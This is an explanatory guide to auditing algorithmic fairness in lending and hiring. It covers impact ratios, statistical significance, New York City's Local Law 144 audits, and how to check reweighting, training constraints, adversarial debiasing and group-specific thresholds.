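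IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only predictions in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted the more likely gender for every face the software detected. An auditor who receives a firm's before-and-after figures should therefore ask which cases the firm left out.

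Reducing errors in guessing gender also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in other uses of the same technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested how well 189 facial recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

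### A test that isolates the data

With access to the lender's files and code, an auditor can do what the Gender Shades researchers couldn't. The aim is to change the data and hold everything else constant:

1. Set aside test applicants who appear in neither training file, and get labels for them from a blind review.
2. Train one model on the old file and another on the new file, with the same code, variables, settings and approval threshold.
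3. Repeat the training about ten times on each file with different random starting points, as Ceccon and colleagues did, to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Compare the models' decisions on the same test applicants.

The last step makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the test set includes 500 B applicants whom the blind reviewers would approve. A typical model trained on the old file wrongly refuses 150 of them, or 30%, and one trained on the new file refuses 120, or 24%. The new model approves 45 people whom the old one refused, and refuses 15 whom the old one approved. The margin of error on the 6-point improvement is approximately:

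1.96 × √(45 + 15) / 500 = 3 points

If the auditor had tested each model on a separate group of 500 people, the margin of error would have been about 5.5 points, and the improvement could have been mostly luck.

The files should also be the same size, because more data can improve a model regardless of whose records are added. This lender's files are the same size. If a lender had only added records, its new file would be larger, and the auditor could add 1,500 extra A records to the old file and use that for comparison.

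Finally, the auditor has to separate the new data from any other work the engineers did. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment shows why this matters, since better data also led engineers to try harder. If the lender rewrote its training code while it collected the new records, the auditor needs all four combinations of data and code. Suppose the models wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy A applicants in every case, and the gap between B and A is:

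| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 20 points | 14 points |
| New code | 17 points | 8 points |

The lender's gap fell by 12 points, from 20 to 8. The new data alone reduced it by 6 points and the new code alone by 3. The other 3 points came only from using both together, so the lender would be wrong to credit the data with all 12.

This requires the old file and the old code, which a firm may have no reason to keep once the new model is running. The auditor should ask the firm to save both before the fix begins. If the firm won't release them, it could run the four versions itself while the auditor watches, as long as the auditor chooses the test applicants and keeps their labels secret until the models have made their decisions.

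## Measuring outcomes by group

An auditor who can't get the lender's old files and code can still measure how groups A and B fare under the model it uses now. An outcome audit has seven steps:

1. Choose the decision, such as approval or refusal of a personal loan.
2. Choose the pool, such as everyone who applied last year.
3. Choose the groups, including intersections such as women in group B.
4. Choose the measure, such as the selection rate or an error rate.
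5. Compute the measure for each group and compare the results.
6. Test whether chance could explain the difference.
7. Interpret the result by asking what caused the difference and whether the lender can justify it.

Calculating outcomes by group takes minutes in a spreadsheet. Most disputes about outcome audits concern the choices made beforehand and how to interpret the results.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

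The most common comparison is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the most favoured group's rate. The lender's officers approved 40% of group B and 60% of group A, so the ratio for B is 40/60 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning the practice may disadvantage a group enough to need a justification.

The four-fifths rule comes from US employment law. As Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, four federal agencies issued it in 1978 as part of their guidelines on hiring tests. An employer whose test had no adverse impact could skip the costly work of proving that the test was valid, so employers had a strong reason to stay above 0.8. But the agencies called the figure a "rule of thumb" for deciding which employers to look at, and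 it has never been the legal definition of discrimination.

In court, a plaintiff starts with statistical evidence of a gap, and the employer can respond by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. To assess evidence of a gap, judges usually rely on tests of statistical significance rather than a cutoff of 0.8 for the ratio. They have accepted such evidence when the ratio was above 0.8 and rejected it when the ratio was below, especially if few people had applied.

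### Why the size of each group matters

The ratio takes no account of how many people it describes. To test whether chance could explain a gap, an auditor can divide the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If 20 people from each group apply, and the lender approves 12 from A and 8 from B, then p is 50% and z is:

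0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 0.20 / 0.158 = 1.3

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The same rates give very different results in larger groups:

| Applicants in each group | Approved from A | Approved from B | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.35 to 1.27 |
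| 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 0.67 | 12.6 | 0.63 to 0.71 |

With 20 applicants in each group, one more approval in B and one fewer in A would have raised the ratio to 9/11 = 0.82, above the threshold. With 200 in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the range for the ratio still reaches 0.82. The auditor can be confident that the lender treats the groups differently and slightly less confident that the true ratio is below 0.8.

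As with group shares, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a very large sample. If 20,000 people from each group applied and the lender approved 60% of A and 59% of B, the gap would be 2 standard errors, but the ratio of B's approval rate to A's would be 0.98. Raghavan and Kim note that courts consider the size of a gap as well as its significance, so an auditor should report both.

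### Problems that more data doesn't solve

The four-fifths rule is stricter for selective employers than for lenient ones. In Raghavan and Kim's example, a selective employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. A lenient employer hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81. Only the selective employer falls below the 0.8 threshold, but its gap is 5 jobs per 1,000 Black applicants, compared with 170 at the lenient one. The lenient employer's disparity also looks larger when measured by rejections, since it turns away 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones, a ratio of 2.7. Auditors can avoid being misled by reporting the gap in percentage points alongside the ratio.

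For the many models that produce a score, the result also depends on the cut-off. A firm could choose a cut-off at which the groups have similar selection rates even though one group ranks lower overall. If recruiters then work down from the top of the ranking, comparing selection rates at the cut-off will not reveal that group's disadvantage.

The choice of pool can move the ratio without any change in how the lender decides. Suppose 200 people from each group apply, and the lender approves 120 from A and 80 from B. Two things could then happen to group B:

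| | B applicants | B approvals | B selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.67 |
| An outreach campaign attracts 200 more people, and the lender approves 40 of them | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Branch staff discourage 60 people whom the lender would have refused | 140 | 80 | 57% | 0.95 |

The campaign makes the lender look worse even though 40 more people get loans, while discouraging applicants makes it look much better without helping anyone in group B. Some tools have no obvious pool. If software searches a job site and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the auditor has to decide whether to count everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications.

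An audit result applies only to the dataset used. A model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta. Before launch, the firm has to guess who will apply, which gives it some freedom to choose data that favors its model. It could add well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group to the audit data, which would raise that group's selection rate without changing the model. It could also use a small dataset, so that a gap is less likely to be statistically significant.

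A regulator might try to prevent this by keeping its own test data, as Gillis proposes for loan pricing. Raghavan and Kim think this would be very expensive for hiring, because the data must contain the exact inputs each model needs. A model that scores video interviews can only be tested on video interviews. Lenders' inputs are probably more alike, so the idea may be more practical for credit.

### Adding measures of accuracy

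Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. Consider a lender that approves half of each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Approved | 50 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 30 |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the model refuses 12 of the 60 people in group A who would repay and 30 of the 60 in group B, where its decisions are no better than chance.

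Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison of selection rates in audits before launch and add three measurements:

- **Predictive validity** is the model's overall accuracy. It includes precision, the share of approved applicants who would repay, and recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. The auditor should measure both at the threshold the firm will actually use.
- **Differential validity** is the difference in accuracy between groups. In the example, precision is 96% for A and 60% for B.
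- **Subgroup calibration** is whether a score means the same thing for each group. If 70% of A applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, but 80% of B applicants with that score do, the model underrates group B.

A developer can measure these before launch, using past cases with known results. After launch, the results of rejected applicants stay unknown.

All three measurements use labels, so label bias can distort them. Selection rates don't use labels, which is a good reason to keep them in the audit. Raghavan and Kim also want firms to document how they define their labels, and to check whether the best model for one group differs greatly from the best model for another. A large difference can be a sign of label bias, though researchers are still working out how to measure it in complex models. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later legal challenges,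 because immunity would reward firms for choosing convenient data.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish outcome audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) contains the law, the rules and the official guidance.

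| Matter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. |
| Tools that select or classify people | Selection rate and impact ratio for each category |
| Tools that score people | Share of each category scoring above the median for all applicants, and the impact ratio of those shares |
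| Categories | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two |
| Data | Records of real use, from one or more employers. Test data are allowed if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, which the city does not define. |
| Permitted omissions | Impact ratios for categories with less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still give the number of applicants and their rate. |
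| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, with the date, data source, number of applicants, rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown |
| Timing | Within the year before the employer uses the tool |
| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counting separately |

The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It doesn't cover age or disability. The city also forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex, which rules out estimates from surnames and addresses. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

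The city's own example of an audit shows the effect of small categories. It has 2,571 applicants, and the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, an auditor could leave their ratio out, and every remaining ratio would be above 0.8. Seventeen people are too few to show whether the tool is fair to them.

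For tools that score people, the median can be the wrong cutoff for comparing groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The published ratio would be 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group and 4 from the other, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of the law's enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already checked, where DCWP had found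 only one.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law.

DCWP missed most of what the state auditors found, even though the calculations under Local Law 144 are mostly division and the city has technical experts in its Office of Technology and Innovation. DCWP didn't consult those experts when deciding whether companies had broken the law, and it didn't use its own enforcement workbook. The state auditors blamed the poor reviews on this failure to follow procedures. The case complicates the claim that regulators can handle simple checks but lack the expertise for difficult ones.

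DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached DCWP. In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office. It declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to investigate all the potential problems the auditors had found.

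Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive approach across DCWP's work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published under the law, because the city keeps no public register. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The low number doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, since employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. For example, the law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues called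 this situation "null compliance".

Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

The ratios above 0.8 are not always reassuring, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. For example, suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 90 of 200 people from group B, or 45%. The ratio is 0.90, but the tool also scored 50 people whose group is unknown:

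- If all 50 belong to B and the tool rejected them, B's selection rate is 90/250 = 36% and the ratio is 0.72.
- If all 50 belong to B and the tool selected them, B's selection rate is 140/250 = 56% and the ratio is 1.12.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could do the calculation might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require.

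In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rules require. Auditors had interpreted the rules differently on which groups could serve as the comparison. Two audits provide little evidence of how the tools treat real people, because one generated applicants' scores at random and the other used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

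Some employers' reports also contained identical results, apparently from the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

### How pooling jobs can hide a disparity

The city lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. This can make a disparity disappear, as in an invented example with two jobs:

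| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse worker | 160 of 200 (80%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.56 |
| Both jobs together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |

Group B is selected at a lower rate for both jobs, but most of its members apply for the warehouse job, which is easier to get. That raises B's overall selection rate enough to hide the gap. Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and so could select equal shares of men and women overall.

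Bommasani and colleagues, from Stanford and two other universities, found that pooling data had hidden disparities. They obtained data from pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

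Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, and no group's ratio was below 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis of pooled data.

The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race.

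| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the rate of the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Even grouping the positions by occupation was enough to hide the problem in every field except architecture and engineering.

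Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model. In a study it funded, outside researchers confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact during training. Those seven may not be among the models with disparities. Still, the case shows why checking that a firm applied a fairness method can't replace measuring what happened to real applicants.

Nobody has established the cause. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she suspects behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also pointed out that the models learned from each firm's existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.

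About 60% of applicants in the study gave no race, and the data come from one vendor with an unusual method. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how good the applicants were, or whether pymetrics could have used a less discriminatory alternative, so their results don't prove that any employer broke the law. But the findings do give regulators a strong reason to require results for each position, which New York's guidance doesn't require.

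An auditor who tests hundreds of positions separately needs a stricter threshold for significance, because some gaps will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues chose a threshold that would keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less. Without it, they would have found adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions instead of 10.6%.

Jobs with few applicants cause the opposite error. With 30 applicants from each group, selection rates of 60% and 40% are only 1.5 standard errors apart, so an auditor would often miss a real disparity of that size. A statistician can regain some precision by averaging the gaps within each job. In the invented example, the average would show that group B does worse. For the doctors and nurses, the gaps would still cancel out, so the auditor also needs to publish the results for each job.

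## Checking a mathematical fairness method

If the lender can't get better labels than its officers' decisions, which approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, it may turn to a mathematical fairness method. Four kinds are common:

| Method | When it acts | What to request | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Before training | The weight on each record, and the training code | The weights, from four counts |
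| Constraint or penalty | During training | The formula the model minimises, and its settings | The gap between groups, with and without the constraint |
| Adversarial debiasing | During training | Both models, their settings and the results of every run | Whether a new model can tell the groups apart from the scores |
| Group-specific thresholds | After training | Scores, groups, thresholds, and the data used to choose the thresholds | Every decision |

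For all four, the auditor also needs the model without the fix as a comparison.

### Reweighting

Reweighting can correct more than the size of a group. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a version in 2012 that also removes the link between group and label in the training file. Each record gets this weight:

(group's share × label's share) / share of records with both

Group B makes up 20% of the repaired file, and 56% of all records are approvals. If approval had nothing to do with group, approved B records would make up 0.20 × 0.56 = 11.2% of the file. They actually make up 8%, so each gets a weight of 11.2/8 = 1.4.

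| Records | Number | Actual share | Share if group didn't matter | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved A | 4,800 | 48% | 44.8% | 0.93 | 4,480 |
| Refused A | 3,200 | 32% | 35.2% | 1.10 | 3,520 |
| Approved B | 800 | 8% | 11.2% | 1.40 | 1,120 |
| Refused B | 1,200 | 12% | 8.8% | 0.73 | 880 |

The weighted approval rate is now 56% in both groups (4,480 of 8,000 and 1,120 of 2,000). An auditor can check all of this in a spreadsheet. To check that the lender used the weights, the auditor can train the model with and without them. If the two models are identical, the weights had no effect.

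Deciding whether these are the right weights is harder. Using them means treating the whole 20-point gap in approvals as bias. In the invented blind review, the gap shrank to 6 points, so an auditor who trusts that review might conclude that the weights overcorrect.

Equal rates in the training file also don't guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions, because the model can still find features that separate the groups. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 32 prediction tasks with one protected characteristic each, such as predicting income or credit risk. They ran each method 20 times per task. Three of the eight were the most widely used, according to a survey they cite:

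| Method | Selection rate, favoured group | Selection rate, disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 points |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 points |
| Adjusting decisions to equalise error rates | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 points |

Reweighting removed more than half of the average gap, but not all of it. The table is a slightly unfair test of the method for equalising error rates, because that method isn't designed to equalise selection rates.

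### Constraints during training

A learning algorithm normally looks for the model with the least error. An engineer can add a penalty for unfairness, so that the algorithm minimises:

error + λ × gap between groups

The engineer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the gap counts. Suppose the algorithm has three models to choose from:

| Model | Error rate | Gap in approval rates | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
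|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12% | 20 points | **12** | 14.0 | 32 |
| Q | 13% | 8 points | 13 | **13.8** | 21 |
| R | 16% | 2 points | 16 | 16.2 | **18** |

The method selects model P, Q or R, depending on λ. A strict constraint instead rules out any model whose gap exceeds a limit. With a limit of 5 points, only R would remain.

The auditor should ask for the results at every value of λ the lender tried. If the lender chose P and never reported Q, nobody outside the company would know that the lender could have cut the gap by 12 points by accepting one extra point of error.

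The auditor also has to check which gap the formula penalises. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares penalties on the Adult income data. A penalty on the difference in selection rates between men and women reduced that difference to 1.3 points but left a gap of 20 points on a measure of error rates. A different penalty left gaps of 2.1 and 2.4 points on the two measures. A firm that used the first penalty could truthfully report the 1.3-point gap and omit the 20-point gap.

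Approval is a yes-or-no decision, and most training algorithms can't directly minimise a gap between groups in such decisions. Engineers therefore substitute a smoother formula based on the model's scores. A model can do well on this formula while the gap in actual approvals stays large, so the auditor should recalculate the gap from the decisions rather than accept the figure in the training log.

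### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. One predicts the outcome, such as repayment. The other, called the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output. The training formula penalises the first model whenever the adversary predicts the group correctly, which pushes the first model towards scores that don't reveal an applicant's group.

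An auditor can test this by training a new adversary on the finished scores. Suppose the lender's adversary reached 0.52, barely better than guessing, but the auditor's reaches 0.75. Then the lender's adversary was too weak, and its failure to identify group B was little evidence that the scores hide group membership.

Even scores that hide the group perfectly can produce unequal mistakes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tests a related technique, which removes group information from a model's internal representation of each person. On one version of the Adult data, the result depended on the threshold:

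| | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tuned for each model, before | 78% | 40 points | 28 points |
| Threshold tuned for each model, after | 69% | 4 points | 40 points |
| Threshold of 0.5, before | 84% | 24 points | 39 points |
| Threshold of 0.5, after | 78% | 1 point | 6 points |

At the tuned thresholds, the technique nearly closed the gap in selection rates but made the gap in error rates much wider. At a threshold of 0.5, it narrowed both gaps. An auditor who tested the model at a threshold the firm doesn't use could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

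### Group-specific thresholds

This method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the score each group needs for approval. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B score above 0.5, and another 20 in group B score between 0.4 and 0.5. If the lender lowers the threshold for group B from 0.5 to 0.4, it approves 60% of each group. Because the method needs only scores and group labels, a firm can apply it to a model that it bought and can't retrain, as Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*.

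An auditor can easily recompute every decision by comparing each score with the relevant threshold. It is harder to judge whether approving the extra 20 people was right, because that depends on whether the scores are accurate, which an auditor can't determine from the thresholds. If the scores are accurate chances of repayment and average 0.45, about 9 of the 20 will repay and 11 will default. If prejudiced labels have pushed B's scores down, more than 9 will repay, and the lower threshold corrects a mistake.

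### Fairness measures that conflict

Every method aims at a particular measure of fairness. Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. Equalised odds means equal false positive and false negative rates. Predictive parity means equal precision, so an approval is equally likely to be correct in each group. A firm usually can't satisfy all three measures at once.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay a loan. The lender's model has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, which seems fair.

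- In group A, the model approves 48 of the 60 people who would repay. They make up 80% of its approvals, so it approves 60 people in all, including 12 who won't repay. Its false positive rate is 12/40 = 30%.
- In group B, it approves 32 of the 40 people who would repay. It approves 40 people in all, including 8 who won't repay. Its false positive rate is 8/60 = 13%.

The false positive rates have to differ because of an identity that holds for any model:

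false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group who would repay, or its base rate. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, a different p forces a different false positive rate, unless precision is perfect. The lender could choose to equalise other measures instead:

| Per 100 people in each group (A / B) | Equal precision and false negatives | Equal error rates | Equal approvals |
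|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 60 / 40 | 56 / 44 | 50 / 50 |
| Precision | 80% / 80% | 86% / 73% | 88% / 68% |
| False negative rate | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 27% / 15% |
| False positive rate | 30% / 13% | 20% / 20% | 15% / 27% |

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that predictive parity and equal error rates can't generally both hold when base rates differ. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for equalised odds and subgroup calibration. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues therefore conclude that no adjustment to a model's output can satisfy every measure they examined.

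These results rule out exact equality, but near-equality is sometimes possible. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports a method that simultaneously kept differences between groups in selection rates, both error rates and precision to about 5 percentage points. The method changed about 6% of decisions in data on reoffending and 3% in data on income, and it lost some accuracy. An auditor should be suspicious of a firm that reports exact equality on every measure, but not of one that reports small gaps and acknowledges some loss of accuracy.

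The choice of measure can't be reduced to a formula, because it depends partly on which errors matter most. A regulator might care most about false negatives if it is worried about creditworthy people being refused, or about false positives if it is worried about people taking on debts they can't repay. The choice also depends on whether the base rates are believable, which this lender can't check for the people it refused.

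Firms often defend a larger gap by saying that fairness reduces accuracy. In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) objects that accuracy always means agreement with a chosen label, which may be biased. The reweighted model will agree less often with the lender's officers, but if the officers were prejudiced, it could still predict repayment better. Cofone goes too far in calling the trade-off a myth, since fairness can reduce accuracy when the labels are sound. Still, an auditor should always ask which labels the firm measured accuracy against.

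### Fairness that disappears on new data

A fix can work on the data the firm used to tune it but fail on other people's data. Narla applied group-specific thresholds to models in eight evaluations, in areas including credit, healthcare and education. One model predicted maths results for 395 students, and its selection rates for the two sexes differed by 23.5 percentage points. After the fix, the gap on new students was 36.3 percentage points.

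The model had almost memorised its training records, so its scores for those students were much more certain than its scores for new ones. As a result, thresholds chosen on the training records didn't suit new students. When Narla held a quarter of those records out of training and used them to choose the thresholds, the gap fell to 0.7 points. The dataset is small, so neither gap is precise, but a healthcare dataset with 15,830 records showed the same pattern.

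*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found a similar problem in models that classify images. One method improved results for both groups in all seven datasets on the data used to select models, but in only two on separate test data.

The auditor should insist on three separate sets of people: one for training, one for choosing the settings and one for the audit. The firm shouldn't see the audit set until it has finished the model.

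Test data also need to include real outcomes. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) examines a system that equalised the groups' predicted outcomes. On income data, about a third of the original disparity remained in the true outcomes, even though it appeared to have gone on every measure available at the time of the decision. More data would not have solved this.

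Finally, the mix of applicants can change after launch. Suppose the lender's model has error rates of 20% in both groups, and the share of B applicants who would repay rises from 40% to 50%. The model will approve 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of group B, up from 44%, and its precision for B will rise from 73% to 80%. Its error rates will stay the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalised odds still holds when only the base rates change, while some other measures can drift. An auditor who returns a year later should therefore compare both error rates and base rates with the original audit.

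### Results that change from run to run

Most training programs use random numbers determined by a seed, and changing only the seed can change how fair the finished model is. In the experiments on the Adult dataset in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, adversarial debiasing left a selection-rate gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points, while the penalty on selection rates left a gap of 1.3 ± 1.0 points.

A margin of error from one run doesn't include the variation between runs with different seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech recognition model that differed only in their seeds. Results for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as the margin from a single run would suggest.

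A firm could take advantage of this. Suppose the lender trains a model five times and gets gaps of 4, 9, 12, 18 and 22 points. If it deploys the model with the 4-point gap and reports that figure, the result may be partly luck, and retraining could easily produce a gap of 13. The auditor should ask for every run, test the chosen model on new data, and repeat the training with different seeds, as in the test of a data fix.

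Even well-known methods need repeated testing. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them on 136 combinations of datasets and protected characteristics, with five seeds each. They trained 5,440 models, including some without a fix. No method was consistently best, and many fixes changed the fairness measures by no more than 1 point.

Sometimes the decisions themselves are partly random. Narla got different results from identical runs because of the threshold software. A single threshold for each group may not meet a fairness target exactly, so the software can use two thresholds and choose between them at random for people whose scores fall between the two. Two applicants from group B with the same score could then get different answers. Fixing the random seed made Narla's results repeatable, but a regulator may still object to deciding loans at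 random. An auditor can detect random decisions by submitting the same applicants twice.

Numerical settings can also affect an audit's result. *Same Model, Different People* reports that changing how a computer rounded its arithmetic almost never changed the verdict. But when the researchers ran a language model in a compressed format called FP8, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, below the audit's 5-point limit, so the model passed. When the researchers made it select the same number of people as before, it failed again. The auditor should test the model in the format the firm uses.

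### Harm to subgroups

A fix for one characteristic can leave a large gap inside a group. Suppose the lender now approves 56% of both A and B, including 70% of B men but only 42% of B women. The impact ratio between A and B is 1.00, even though B women are approved far less often than B men.

McConvey and colleagues studied a model that predicted which students at an Ontario college would complete their programmes, so that advisers could help the others. Using 168,550 student records, they tried six ways of adjusting the model's output. They treated the model as a vendor's product whose internal workings they couldn't access. Each method handled only one characteristic at a time.

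Two of the six methods, as the researchers had implemented them, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One method raised the international rate to 92.1% and cut the domestic rate to 71.3%, which widened the gap from 16.0 to 20.8 points. When McConvey and colleagues identified the disadvantaged group from the results instead, the same method narrowed the gap. An auditor could find such a mistake by comparing the rates before and after applying the method, without understanding the rest of it.

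Very small groups cause different problems. The college's test data had only 42 students in the category for unknown gender, which also included non-binary students, and most methods did little to help them.

A tiny group can also make a successful fix look like a failure. Narla's test on reoffending data measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups, which often depended on a group of seven Asian defendants and a group of one Native American defendant. When the test included these groups, thresholds widened the gap for two of three models. When it included only groups of at least 30 people, which still covered 1,227 of the 1,235 defendants, thresholds narrowed the gap for all three.

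To test the fix, the auditor should compare every intersectional group before and after it, and report the number of people in each. Very small groups should not determine the headline figure, but the auditor should still list them, since omitting them would hide any harm they suffer. Results can be mixed even in larger groups. When Chen and colleagues divided people by two characteristics at once, the selection rate of the most disadvantaged of the four groups rose in 57 of 84 tests and fell in 4. For the second most favoured group, it rose in 23 and fell in 25.

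### Equality that makes people worse off

A model can treat groups equally by treating them equally badly. Researchers call this levelling down. At the Ontario college, one method narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the model overlooked struggling students. It did so by overlooking many more of both:

| Struggling students wrongly predicted to succeed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
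| Women | 56% | 84% |
| Men | 41% | 73% |
| Gap | 15 points | 10 points |

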